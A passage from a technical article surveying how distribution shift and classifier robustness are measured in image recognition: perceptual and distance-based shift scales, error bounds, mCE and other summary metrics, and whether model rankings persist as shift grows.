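| Elastic stretching | 0.424 | 0.511 | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.404 |

The steps between levels are nearly equal for Gaussian noise and unequal for contrast. Zoom blur causes most of its damage at level 1 and hardly changes at higher levels. For elastic stretching, level 2 is the most distorted and level 3 the least, so the levels are out of order by this measure. Pixel error is also higher at level 2 than at level 5.

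The paper presents these numbers as descriptions of distortion and does not claim that they predict difficulty. They do not show that level 2 is harder for a classifier, because stretching moves parts of an object without hiding them, so a large difference from the original may barely affect how recognisable the object is. The numbers are still a good reason to check the order of the levels before drawing a curve through them.

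### Change as people see it

The same setting can affect two photographs in opposite ways. Extra brightness can hide an object in a bright photograph and reveal one in a dark photograph. For this reason, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, arranged images by visible change instead of by setting. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much information a person could extract from the damaged image, as a share of what the original offers. Visual change is then

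Δv = max(0, 1 − VIF).

An image that keeps 70% of its visual information has Δv = 0.3, and one that keeps none has Δv = 1. VIF can exceed 1 when an alteration improves an image, and the formula then gives Δv = 0.

VIF is calculated from statistical models of photographs, damage and human vision. Earlier studies found that it agrees closely with people's opinions of image quality. Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 people through an online work platform to name objects rather than rate damage. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds and picked one of 16 categories. The experiment covered 14 transformations, including several kinds of noise and blur, and produced about 70,000 answers on damaged images. Shen and colleagues mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes to the same 16 categories.

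To make the networks' test sets, they drew the settings of each transformation at random, calculated Δv for every resulting image, and grouped images with equal Δv. They then fitted a smooth, never-rising curve of accuracy against Δv. The average height of that curve between 0 and 1 is the robustness score. One index compares it with the human curve:

human-relative index = 1 − (people's average lead over the network) / (people's average accuracy).

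People's lead over the network counts as zero wherever the network does better. Under frost, a standard ResNet-50 averaged 42.9% accuracy and had an index of 0.521. Those figures imply that people averaged about 81% and led by about 39 points. A second index divides the network's average lead over people by the network's average accuracy. It was 0.011 for this ResNet-50 under frost, so the network was ahead only slightly or over a small part of the range of shifts.

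With Gaussian noise, none of the 21 networks matched people's accuracy over the whole range of Δv, although the best three were more accurate than people above Δv = 0.85. Human accuracy typically declined slowly up to a turning point and quickly after it.

The range of Δv tested affected which networks looked best. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise includes almost no images with Δv below 0.5, and across nine corruptions the benchmark covers only 33% to 59% of the scale. Shen and colleagues found that one ResNet-50 trained on restyled images beat a related model on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise but lost to it over the full range of Δv. Which ranking is more useful depends on the application. For example, ImageNet-C's narrower range might be a better test for a camera that rarely produces light noise.

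Images with the same amount of visual change can still differ in how hard they are for networks. At a given Δv, people did about equally well with Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise, with no statistically significant differences between the curves. Under strong noise (Δv above 0.8), the networks did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise. The scale also covers only pixel-level changes, so it can't order rotated digits by size of shift.

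A different test found an even weaker link between image quality and network accuracy. Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, scored ImageNet-C with four automatic quality measures, which are computed from the damaged image alone. They compared the scores with the accuracy of three networks on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the combinations fall in the same order by quality as by accuracy, and 0 would mean no relation. The twelve correlations, one for each pairing of measure and network, ran from 0.007 to 0.429.

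The measures did little better on single images. Given one image that a network classified correctly and one that it misclassified, a quality score picked out the correctly classified one between 48% and 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Part of the weakness may come from pooling 15 corruptions, since a measure could track accuracy well as fog thickens and still fail to compare fog with blur. These measures also score an image without comparing it with its original, so the result doesn't carry over directly to Δv.

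### Distance from the training images

A classifier learns from particular images, so a scale might do better to start from those images than from human vision. The shift intensity of Friedman and Chowers, the share of the test region that lies outside the training region, is such a scale. In symbols,

I = 1 − |supp(p_train) ∩ supp(p_shift)| / |supp(p_shift)|.

Here supp(p) is the support of p, and the vertical bars denote size. If a distribution spreads thinly over the whole space, a region that holds 99% of the probability replaces the support.

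The formula does not account for density, meaning how often images occur within the support. Suppose 99% of a training set shows streets by day and 1% by night, and a test set reverses the proportions. The supports are the same, so I = 0, although nearly all the test images are of a kind that was rare in training. Friedman and Chowers acknowledge this limitation but argue that it matters little for images, because large datasets seldom contain the same picture many times. However, a dataset with few repeated pictures can still contain far more images of one kind, such as streets by day, than of another.

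Intensity also can't be calculated for ordinary photographs, because nobody knows the support of their distribution. Friedman and Chowers therefore use a nearest-neighbour distance as well. For M test images,

1NN = (1/M) · Σ (distance from test image x to the closest training image).

Shift can be measured as the average distance from each test image to its closest training image. If two test images lie 0.2 and 0.6 from their closest training images, the average is 0.4. This distance keeps growing after the training and test supports stop overlapping. It depends on the metric used to compare images and on the size of the training set, since more training images leave smaller gaps. Even D0 has a distance above zero, so the relevant quantity is the increase over D0.

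On the images that imitate CIFAR-10, the drop in accuracy was mostly linear in this distance. Accuracy fell more slowly for models trained with augmentation, which adds random alterations to the training images. The distance does not depend on any classifier's predictions, so the linear trend is not an artifact of how the scale is spaced. The trend suggests that distance from the training data might one day help predict how much accuracy will drop on a new test set.

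The evidence for that is narrow, because it comes from 32 × 32 images in ten classes, all from one generator. An average distance can also be the same whether every image in a test set has moved slightly or a few have moved a lot. A linear decline cannot continue once accuracy reaches chance. On the noisy digits, the ResNet-50 lost 74 percentage points between D0 and D2 and only 15 over the next eight degrees, while the images' pixel distance from the clean digits kept growing.

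Distance can also be measured inside a network. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) compares a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute, on clean ImageNet and on ImageNet-C. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. To make the distance computable, the paper assumes that the means and covariances of the activations fully describe their distributions. For a single activation with a bell-shaped distribution, the squared distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The paper averages the distance over the layers.

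Error increased with distance from the clean images. Within one corruption, a straight line estimated accuracy from distance to within about 1 to 2 percentage points on average. A line fitted to one corruption and applied to others of the same broad category, such as noise or blur, was off by about 5 to 15 points on average. The estimates for a given corruption were typically all too high or all too low, so two corruptions could be equally far from the clean images but reduce accuracy by different amounts.

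The method needs no labels, which makes it useful for images that have just arrived from a camera. But it measures shift using each network's own activations, so the same test sets can be spaced differently, and possibly ordered differently, on another network's scale.

### A limit on the loss

One distance does come with a mathematical guarantee. The total variation distance between p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set B of images:

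TV(p, q) = max over B of |q(B) − p(B)|.

The scale of shift is a distance between two distributions, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. Under covariate shift, a classifier's error rate can change by no more than this distance.

To see why, let e(x) be the probability of a wrong answer on image x, which covariate shift leaves unchanged. Then

OOD error − ID error = Σ e(x) · (q(x) − p(x)),

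where the sum runs over all possible images (for continuous brightness values, an integral replaces it). Each e(x) lies between 0 and 1. The sum is therefore largest if the classifier is always wrong where q(x) exceeds p(x) and always right elsewhere. In that case it equals the total excess of q over p, which is TV(p, q). Swapping p and q gives the same limit for a fall in error, so

|OOD error − ID error| ≤ TV(p, q).

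How much accuracy falls at a given total variation distance depends on whether the images that became more common are ones the classifier gets wrong. The classifier from the first section is right on 99% of neat digits and 60% of smudged ones. If the share of smudged digits rises from 10% to 70%, and neat and smudged digits each look the same as before, the total variation distance is 0.6. The bound allows a loss of 60 percentage points, but accuracy falls by 23.4 points, which is 0.6 times the 39-point gap between the two kinds of digit. Under the same shift, a classifier that was right on every neat digit and wrong on every smudged one would lose the full 60 points, while one that read both kinds equally well would lose nothing.

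Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a looser version of the bound for two classes. They use a divergence equal to twice the total variation distance and add a term for changes in labelling, which is zero under covariate shift. They also note that finite samples from arbitrary distributions don't give an accurate estimate of the divergence, and that the maximum over all sets B includes sets on which no realistic classifier would concentrate its errors. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls the bound over-pessimistic for the second reason.

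*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) shows how loose it can be to bound OOD error by ID error plus total variation distance. Let the training distribution p be uniform on the numbers from 0 to 1, and the test distribution q be uniform on those from 0 to 0.5. The total variation distance is 0.5, so the bound allows a classifier with 1% ID error to have up to 51% OOD error. But q(x) is never more than twice p(x), so OOD error can be at most 2%. This tighter limit is available only because q stays inside the support of p.

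The total variation distance reaches 1 when p and q have disjoint supports, because taking B to be the support of q gives q(B) = 1 and p(B) = 0. The bound on the rise in error is then 100 percentage points, and no classifier's error can rise by more than that on any data. Noisy digits fall almost entirely outside the support of the clean ones, so every noisy set from D1 to D10 is at a distance of almost 1 from D0, even though the network in the first section scored 69.7% at D1 and 10.8% at D10. The derivation also assumes that the labelling rule stays the same outside the support of p, as discussed in the first section.

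Ben-David and colleagues address the first two weaknesses by considering only sets of images that a chosen family of classifiers can pick out. One can then estimate the distance by training a classifier from that family to tell training images from test images. If the best one is wrong 25% of the time on equal numbers of each, the distance is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 in total variation units. A full bound on the OOD error uses a related distance, based on the images where two classifiers in the family disagree, and adds a term for how well the best single classifier in the family does on both kinds of image.

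This makes the distance measurable but still doesn't make it useful for measuring noise. The background alone separates clean digits from D1 digits almost perfectly, so any family of classifiers that can check it already gives a distance near 1 at D1. Nearest-neighbour and Wasserstein distances avoid this problem because they depend on how far apart images are, as well as on whether the distributions overlap. But they give no comparable limit on the error unless one also assumes that e(x) changes slowly from one image to the next.

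### Familiar to one model, new to another

The size of a shift depends on the training data, so it can differ between models tested on the same images. The corruptions in ImageNet-C were unfamiliar to networks trained on ImageNet. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most of these corruptions are familiar to models trained on images from the web, where blur, noise and JPEG compression are common.

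They give three kinds of evidence. They easily found images with corruptions similar to ImageNet-C's in LAION-400M, a large public collection of web images. They also found that many models' accuracy had levelled off at a high value on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. Finally, they compared image features using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which, like Schneider and colleagues' measure, reduces each set of features to its mean and covariance. The distance from the LAION images was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own benchmark, LAION-C.

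The search results are the most direct evidence, but finding examples doesn't show how common they are. High accuracy on ImageNet-C could also come from a real ability to cope with new kinds of corruption. The FID values rank the two benchmarks but don't show that a distance of 40 is small enough to count as in-distribution. Together, the results make it doubtful that a web-trained model's accuracy on ImageNet-C measures how it copes with unfamiliar images.

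LAION-C uses six distortions expected to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. Each distortion has five levels, tuned so that at the highest, either people or a standard vision transformer (a common network design) could only guess. LAION-C is therefore harder partly by design, so its difficulty alone can't prove that it is further from the training data.

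A training experiment separates unfamiliarity from lost information. Li, Klein and colleagues took a large vision transformer pre-trained on web images and trained it further on more than 336,000 ImageNet images with the LAION-C distortions. They tested it before and after on the benchmark, which uses other photographs:

| Accuracy (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
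| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Glitches | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Undistorted images | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Both columns use the same test images, with the same severity levels and the same visual change from the originals. With vertical lines, the further training raised accuracy from 51% to 93%. Most of the original drop in accuracy therefore came from the model's lack of experience with the distortion, not from information missing from the images.

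Ranking the distortions by how hard people find them would not have given the right order either. Nineteen people classified the same kinds of image in a laboratory, viewing each for 2.5 seconds. The best model did about as well as the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, but far better on stickers, geometric shapes and the luminance checkerboard. Covering part of an object evidently lowers people's accuracy more than that of the best networks, so a scale based on human accuracy would overstate the strength of those distortions for such networks.

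Outsiders can't inspect the training images of many commercial models. Li, Klein and colleagues tested two such models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For these models, an experimenter can report the test sets' order, settings and visual change, but can only guess how far the test sets are from the training data.

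## The accuracy curve and the numbers that summarise it

An accuracy curve plots a classifier's accuracy against the degree of shift. To rank many models, researchers usually reduce each curve to a single number. For a family that ends at D5, four simple summaries are:

- Mean accuracy is the average over D1 to D5. It discards where the losses occur, so the same five accuracies in another order would give the same score.
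- Worst-degree accuracy is the lowest accuracy at any degree. It discards every other point.
- The slope is that of a straight line fitted to accuracy against degree. It discards the height of the curve and any bends.
- The range above a floor is the largest degree up to which accuracy never drops below a chosen minimum. It discards how far above the floor the model stays, and everything that happens afterwards.

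### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models have these accuracies:

| Accuracy (%) | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 88 | 86 | 84 | 50 | 20 |
| Model B | 90 | 80 | 72 | 64 | 58 | 54 |

Model A barely declines up to D3 and then collapses. Model B loses accuracy early and then levels off. Their curves cross between D3 and D4, and the summaries disagree about which model is better:

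| Summary | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy, D1 to D5 | 65.6% | 65.6% | tie |
| Mean accuracy, D1 to D4 | 77.0% | 68.5% | A |
| Worst-degree accuracy | 20% | 54% | B |
| Slope, in points per degree | −13.3 | −7.3 | B |
| Largest degree with at least 80% | D3 | D1 | A |
| Largest degree with at least 60% | D3 | D3 | tie |
| Largest degree with at least 50% | D4 | D5 | B |

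Mean accuracy is the share of correct answers a user would get if D1 to D5 were equally common. Model A leads by an average of 14 points over D1 to D3, and model B leads by an average of 21 points over D4 and D5. Model A therefore makes fewer mistakes overall if less than 40% of the shifted images come from D4 and D5 (assuming an even mix within each group). Model A is the better choice for an app that names birds in mostly well-focused photographs.

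The mean also depends on the spacing of the degrees, which is often arbitrary, and on where the series ends. Leaving out D5 turns the tie into a lead of 8.5 points for model A. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal image features, similarly omits severity level 5 of ImageNet-C because that level alters the images too drastically.

Worst-degree accuracy suits uses in which strong shifts occur and mistakes under them have serious consequences, such as reading road signs in dense fog. Model B does better on this measure. But when a curve falls steadily, its worst point is its last, so the result depends on how far the experimenter extended the series. If the images at the end are unreadable, every model scores near chance on them.

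An accuracy of 54% may also be too low to rely on. If the system can detect dense fog and hand over to a person, model A could be more useful, because its accuracy stays at 84% or better up to D3. The range above a floor measures this advantage. The floor should be chosen to suit the application before anyone sees the curves, because a floor of 80% favours model A and one of 50% favours model B.

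Friedman and Chowers plot each model's drop in accuracy against either the angle between latent regions or the nearest-neighbour distance from the training images, and summarise it with the slope of a fitted line. A "robustness slope" of 0 means the model loses no accuracy, and a strongly negative slope means it loses accuracy quickly. A classifier that always guesses also has a slope of 0, so the slope needs to appear alongside accuracy, as it does in their plots.

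The drop in their data was mostly linear, so a straight line fits that drop better than it fits model A's. The line fitted to model A's accuracies predicts 103% at D0 and 63% at D3, but the actual values are 90% and 84%.

### Dividing by AlexNet's errors

To put ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Let E(s, c) be the model's error rate, one minus its accuracy, on corruption c at severity level s. The corruption error is

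CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c),

where both sums run over the five levels. The mean corruption error averages this ratio over the 15 corruptions:

mCE = (1/15) · Σ CE(c).

Papers usually multiply the result by 100, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower scores are better. Models A and B would tie on this measure because each model's error rates over the five levels add up to 172 points.

Dividing by AlexNet's error gives more weight to improvements on corruptions where that error is lower. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise. Cutting a model's error by 10 percentage points therefore lowers its corruption error by 17.7 points for brightness (10/56.5) but 10.8 points for impulse noise (10/92.3). Within one corruption, all five levels count equally because the formula adds up the errors before dividing.

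A second measure, relative corruption error, looks only at what the model loses compared with clean images:

relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)].

The relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions. (The published formula has no brackets, so it could also mean subtracting the clean error only once. The published results fit subtraction at every level.)

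The two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same classifier. VGG-11, a network from 2014, has an error rate of 31.0% on clean images, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Under JPEG compression both have an error rate of about 61%, so VGG-11's corruption error is 100. But VGG-11's error rate has risen by about 30 percentage points and AlexNet's by only 17, so VGG-11's relative corruption error is 174. By that measure VGG-11 looks much worse than AlexNet, although it is equally accurate on compressed images and more accurate on clean ones.

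Over all 15 corruptions, VGG-11 has an mCE of 93.5 and a relative mCE of 123.3, compared with 76.7 and 105.0 for ResNet-50. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude from results like these that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that most of the improvement on corrupted images came from better overall accuracy. Relative error is a somewhat harsh test of that claim, since a more accurate model has more accuracy to lose. But higher clean accuracy doesn't always mean a larger loss, since ResNet-50 has a lower relative mCE than the less accurate VGG-11. DenseNet-121 is slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, but it has a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8).

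*CNS-Bench* uses both measures on its generated images and reports a similar conflict between newer models:

| | Accuracy at s = 0 | Accuracy at s = 2.5 | Mean CE | Mean relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 79% | 0.359 | 0.686 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87% | 81% | 0.420 | 0.230 |

ConvNeXt-B makes fewer errors over the whole range, but CLIP loses less accuracy as the shift grows. Corruption error is the more relevant measure for someone who needs correct labels. Relative error is more useful for studying what makes accuracy decline, if clean accuracy is reported beside it.

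Relative error also weights the corruptions more unevenly than ordinary mCE does. AlexNet loses 13 points under brightness changes and about 49 under impulse noise, so a one-point loss on brightness counts almost four times as much as one on impulse noise, compared with 1.6 times in ordinary mCE.

### The first scale at which an image fails

The summaries so far describe whole test sets, but an experimenter can also follow a single image as the shift grows. *CNS-Bench* defines an image's failure point as the smallest scale at which the classifier mislabels it:

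failure point = min { s : f(x(s)) ≠ y },

where x(s) is the image at scale s and y is its label. If the classifier is right at 0, 0.5 and 1 but wrong at 1.5, the measured failure point is 1.5, although the first mistake may come anywhere between 1 and 1.5. An image that is still correct at 2.5, the strongest published scale, has no measured failure point. Calculating an average failure point would therefore require a guess about what happens beyond 2.5.

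Let F(s) be the share of images that have failed at or before scale s, and let acc(s) be the accuracy at that scale. F(s) equals 1 − acc(s) at every scale only if every image starts correct and never recovers after its first failure.

To see why, count only failures that occur under some shift, so that F(0) = 0. Then F(0) equals 1 − acc(0) only if accuracy at s = 0 is 100%, which means that every image starts correct. If so, F(s) includes the images that are wrong at s and those that failed earlier but are right again at s:

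F(s) = 1 − acc(s) + (share of images that failed earlier and are correct at s).

The last term is zero at every scale only if no image recovers. (Giving images that start wrong a failure point of 0 removes the first condition, but those images must then stay wrong too.)

For example, suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 images wrong at every scale. Another 12 have failed by s = 1, but the classifier gets 5 of those right again at s = 1. Then F(1) is 12%, while the error rate at s = 1 is 17%.

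Real classifiers do not meet these conditions. Those in *CNS-Bench* have accuracies between 81% and 94% at s = 0, so they already misclassify some images there. The accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 rises from 87% to 88% between s = 0 and s = 0.5. Both scales contain the same scenes, so it must classify some scenes correctly at s = 0.5 that it misclassified at s = 0.

*CNS-Bench* describes its failure-point histograms as counts of the misclassified images at each scale. An image misclassified at scales 1.5, 2 and 2.5 is then counted three times, and the histogram is the accuracy curve upside down. A histogram of first failures would count that image once, at 1.5, and would add information that the accuracy curve lacks.

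If models A and B had no recoveries, their accuracy curves would show how many images first fail at each degree. Out of 100 images, model A would have 64 first failures at D4 and D5, and model B would have 10. Both models have a mean accuracy of 65.6%, so the average image would stay correctly classified through 3.28 of the five shifted degrees.

### Averaging over kinds of shift

An average over several kinds of shift can rise while accuracy on one of them falls sharply. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared training methods on CIFAR-10-C, which applies ImageNet-C's kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10. One method added Gaussian noise to the training images. Another, adversarial training, used images altered specifically to cause mistakes. Some of the results, averaged over the five severity levels, were:

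| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 |
| Mean over 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 |
| mCE (lower is better) | 100 | 98 | 108 |

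Training with Gaussian noise raised mean accuracy by 5.6 points but lowered accuracy by 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast. A buyer who saw only the mean might choose this model for a foggy harbour, where a model with ordinary training would work much better.

Yin and colleagues explain the trade-off by the size of the patterns each corruption affects. Noise mainly disturbs fine detail, while fog and low contrast mainly change broad areas of light and dark. Training with noise teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns. Their tests with noise confined to fine or broad patterns support this explanation, but it is incomplete. When they trained a network with noise that matched fog's mix of fine and broad patterns, its accuracy at the strongest fog level dropped from 74% to 46%.

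Adversarial training improved mean accuracy but worsened mCE, which here uses the ordinarily trained network as its baseline instead of AlexNet. On impulse noise, the error rate fell from 45.7% to 31.2%, lowering the corruption error from 100 to 68. On brightness, the error rate rose from 5.1% to 13.0%, raising the corruption error from 100 to 255. The 8-point rise on brightness therefore affected mCE more than the 14-point fall on impulse noise. The choice of baseline can thus change which model has the lower mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong, which would make mCE a plain average of error rates. This is true for putting corruptions on a common scale, but not for comparing models.

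A more recent comparison shows uneven gains without a large hidden loss. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) tunes the way training images are altered, in this case by blending pairs of them. A ResNet-50 trained this way had an mCE of 68.4 on ImageNet-C, compared with 76.7 without augmentation. Averaging the published error rates within each group of corruptions gives:

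| Mean error (%) | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 73.3 | 64.8 | 53.8 | 54.5 |
| Tuned blending | 57.0 | 63.3 | 47.0 | 49.0 |

The three noise corruptions account for almost half of the total reduction in error, although they make up only a fifth of the benchmark. The error rate rose by 1 point under defocus blur and did not change under glass blur. The method would therefore not help someone whose camera is often out of focus, even though it improves mCE.

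Noise counts three times in ImageNet-C because the benchmark includes three similar versions of it. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) says that two corruptions overlap when networks that cope well with one also tend to cope well with the other. It argues that the choice of corruptions strongly affects the quality of a robustness estimate, and that benchmark designers should account for overlap. Removing near-duplicates would stop one kind of robustness from counting several times, but it would not show how often each corruption occurs in use.

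Two networks with the same score can also have different strengths. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) compares a ResNet-50 trained with patches of noise to one trained partly on restyled images. Both have an mCE of 0.693. Without the noise corruptions, the first has an mCE of 0.718 and the second 0.699, so the first does better on noise and slightly worse on the rest.

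The differences can be larger between natural kinds of shift. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) tested networks on photographs of shopfronts. A ResNet-50 trained on recent North American images had an error rate of 27.2% on similar photographs. The rate was 28.6% on photographs from an older camera, about 28% on two sets from earlier years, and 56.7% on photographs from France. The average over these four shifted sets is 35.3%, which isn't close to the rate on any of them.

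Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues also tested DeepAugment, which alters training images by passing them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network. It cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R's drawings and sculptures from 63.9% to 57.8%, but raised its error on French shopfronts from 56.7% to 59.1%. They found no method that helped consistently, and suggest that robustness has several dimensions that a single score can't measure.

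### When one number is enough

The main argument for a single number is that it lets readers compare dozens of models from different papers, provided everyone uses the same test images and formula. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports results on a wider set of corruptions, but uses only the original 15 when comparing with other papers or with RobustBench, a public ranking of models. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) defines corruption robustness as mean accuracy over 19 corruptions at five levels. Averages over 15 and 19 corruptions are not directly comparable, even if both papers call the result "corruption robustness".

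One number is enough to choose between two models if one of them is at least as accurate at every degree and under every kind of shift. That model will do at least as well on any weighted average, on worst-degree accuracy and on the range above a floor. It may still do worse on slope and relative corruption error, because neither reflects the starting level. If the curves cross, which model has the higher average depends on the weights, so the average is a sound basis for choosing only if its weights match the intended use.

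A single number can also be used to quickly check a new version of a model. A clear fall in mean accuracy shows that the model has become worse on some images, but accuracy may have fallen on some images even if the mean is unchanged. *CNS-Bench* gives average scores for its more than 40 classifiers but urges researchers to report accuracy at each scale as well. For ImageNet-C, this means reporting 75 accuracies on corrupted images and one on clean images for each model. These fit easily in an appendix and let readers apply their own weights.

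## Whether robustness at one degree of shift carries over to the next

Strongly shifted images are often scarce, so developers may have to choose between classifiers by testing them on mildly shifted ones. They then assume that the model that is more accurate under a mild shift will also be more accurate under a stronger shift of the same kind. This assumption is only about how the models rank, so the amount of accuracy they lose does not determine whether it holds.

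### From D4 to D6 on noisy digits

Li and colleagues tested the assumption by training models on clean and very lightly noisy digits (D0 and D1 of NoisyMNIST) and evaluating them on noisier ones. They trained a four-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-50 from scratch, each with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) and with more than 20 domain generalisation methods. ERM is ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on the training images. Domain generalisation methods are designed to improve accuracy on distributions not seen in training, often by finding patterns that hold in all the training distributions, here D0 and D1.

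For each method and network, they trained 20 models with different initial weights and hyperparameters. They picked the three most accurate at D4 and measured the same three at D5 and D6. Six of the nine methods in their published comparison are:

| Method | Change to ordinary training | Small network: D4, D5, D6 (%) | ResNet-50: D4, D5, D6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 77.8, 47.7, 26.5 | 97.4, 84.0, 54.8 |
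| Mixup | blends images from different training sets | 93.2, 84.1, 69.2 | 85.4, 49.2, 26.6 |
| CAD | learns features that hide which training set an image came from | 94.1, 78.7, 58.6 | 78.8, 50.6, 30.5 |
| VREx | penalises unequal losses on the training sets | 90.1, 74.3, 53.4 | 64.6, 32.1, 17.4 |
| GroupDRO | gives more weight to the training set with the higher loss | 74.0, 50.3, 29.9 | 82.4, 53.1, 30.5 |
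| SD | penalises very large output scores | 81.7, 57.7, 35.7 | 97.8, 92.4, 76.5 |

All the averages fall at each step. Between D4 and D5, the loss ranges from 5 points (SD with ResNet-50) to 36 points (Mixup with ResNet-50). VREx with ResNet-50 loses half its accuracy. Unreadable digits can't explain most of these losses, because SD with ResNet-50 still gets 76.5% right at D6.

A high score at D4 is a poor predictor of accuracy at D6. With ResNet-50, ERM and SD score 97.4% and 97.8% at D4 but differ by 22 percentage points at D6.

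Li and colleagues also claim that the best models at D4 are often much worse than other models under stronger noise. They pooled the models from all the methods, more than 400 for the small network, and compared the three best at each degree. The three best at D4 lost more than 10% of their accuracy by D5, where other models did better. The pattern was similar with ResNet-50, but the differences under strong noise were smaller. Models chosen by their D5 scores will necessarily lead at D5, so only the size of their lead is informative.

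The averages for the nine methods show much less reordering. Of the 72 pairs of methods (36 for each network), only five change order between D4 and D5, and ten between D4 and D6, with one more pair tied at D6. With the small network, for example, CAD leads Mixup by 0.9 points at D4 but trails it by 5.4 at D5 and 10.6 at D6. Each average covers only three models, which sometimes differ widely, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

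Changing the network reorders the methods far more than adding noise does. At D4, 25 of the 36 pairs of methods are in a different order with ResNet-50 than with the small network. VREx drops from third place to last, and ERM rises from eighth to second. So a developer who has compared methods on one network has little reason to expect the same order on another, even at the same degree of shift.

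### Local details and whole shapes

Li and colleagues explain the sharp losses by the features that models rely on. Ordinary training favours whatever best predicts the label, whether or not it survives a shift. On clean digits, they argue, the best predictors are local features, such as a short piece of a stroke. Light noise leaves enough of these features intact, but as noise increases they eventually stop being useful and accuracy drops quickly. A model that relies on the digit's overall shape would lose accuracy at a higher noise level.

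Their evidence is a set of attention maps made with GradCAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. They compared one ERM model with one CAD model on random examples from D0 and D7, choosing these methods because ERM did worst at D10 and CAD did best. The ERM model relied more on local features and the CAD model more on global structure, although both classified clean digits very accurately.

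The maps fit the explanation but are a weak test of it, since they cover only two models, taken from the methods at the two extremes. They also show which parts of an image a model uses, but not how it would perform if it used others. With ResNet-50, ERM beats CAD by 24 points at D6, which complicates the explanation further because it shows that ordinary training doesn't always produce the more fragile model.

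A stronger test would measure how much each of many models depends on local detail, for instance by cutting digits into patches and shuffling them, and then check whether that dependence predicts how much accuracy the model loses between D4 and D5.

### Painting and cartoon styles

Classifiers can also change rank on realistic images. *CNS-Bench* compares five network designs of similar size, all trained on the same ImageNet images, as its generated shifts grow stronger. It ranks them by accuracy drop, the accuracy lost since scale 0. The ranking stays the same at every scale for cartoon style but changes considerably for painting style. With painting style, ViT, a standard vision transformer, loses the least accuracy at a low scale but does worse than the others at high scales.

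A ranking by accuracy drop can change while the ranking by accuracy stays the same. ViT starts from the lowest accuracy of the five, so a small early loss needn't put it ahead of the others. Averaged over all 14 shifts, the accuracies are:

| Accuracy (%) | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| VMamba | 91 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 |
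| DeiT3-B | 91 | 90 | 88 | 84 | 79 |
| ResNet-152 | 89 | 88 | 85 | 80 | 73 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 86 | 82 | 77 | 69 |

The top three are never more than 2 points apart, and ConvNeXt-B loses its lead to VMamba at the strongest scale. ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16 stay fourth and fifth throughout. At s = 1, all five have lost about 1 point or less, so a ranking by average drop at that scale would order models that are practically tied.

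To avoid ranking models on such small differences, the benchmark treats two models as tied if their one-sigma intervals (measured accuracy plus or minus one standard error) overlap. If the benchmark's images were divided equally among the 14 shifts, each shift would have about 2,290 images at each scale. At 85% accuracy, the standard error would be about 0.75 points, so two models would tie if they were within 1.5 points of each other.

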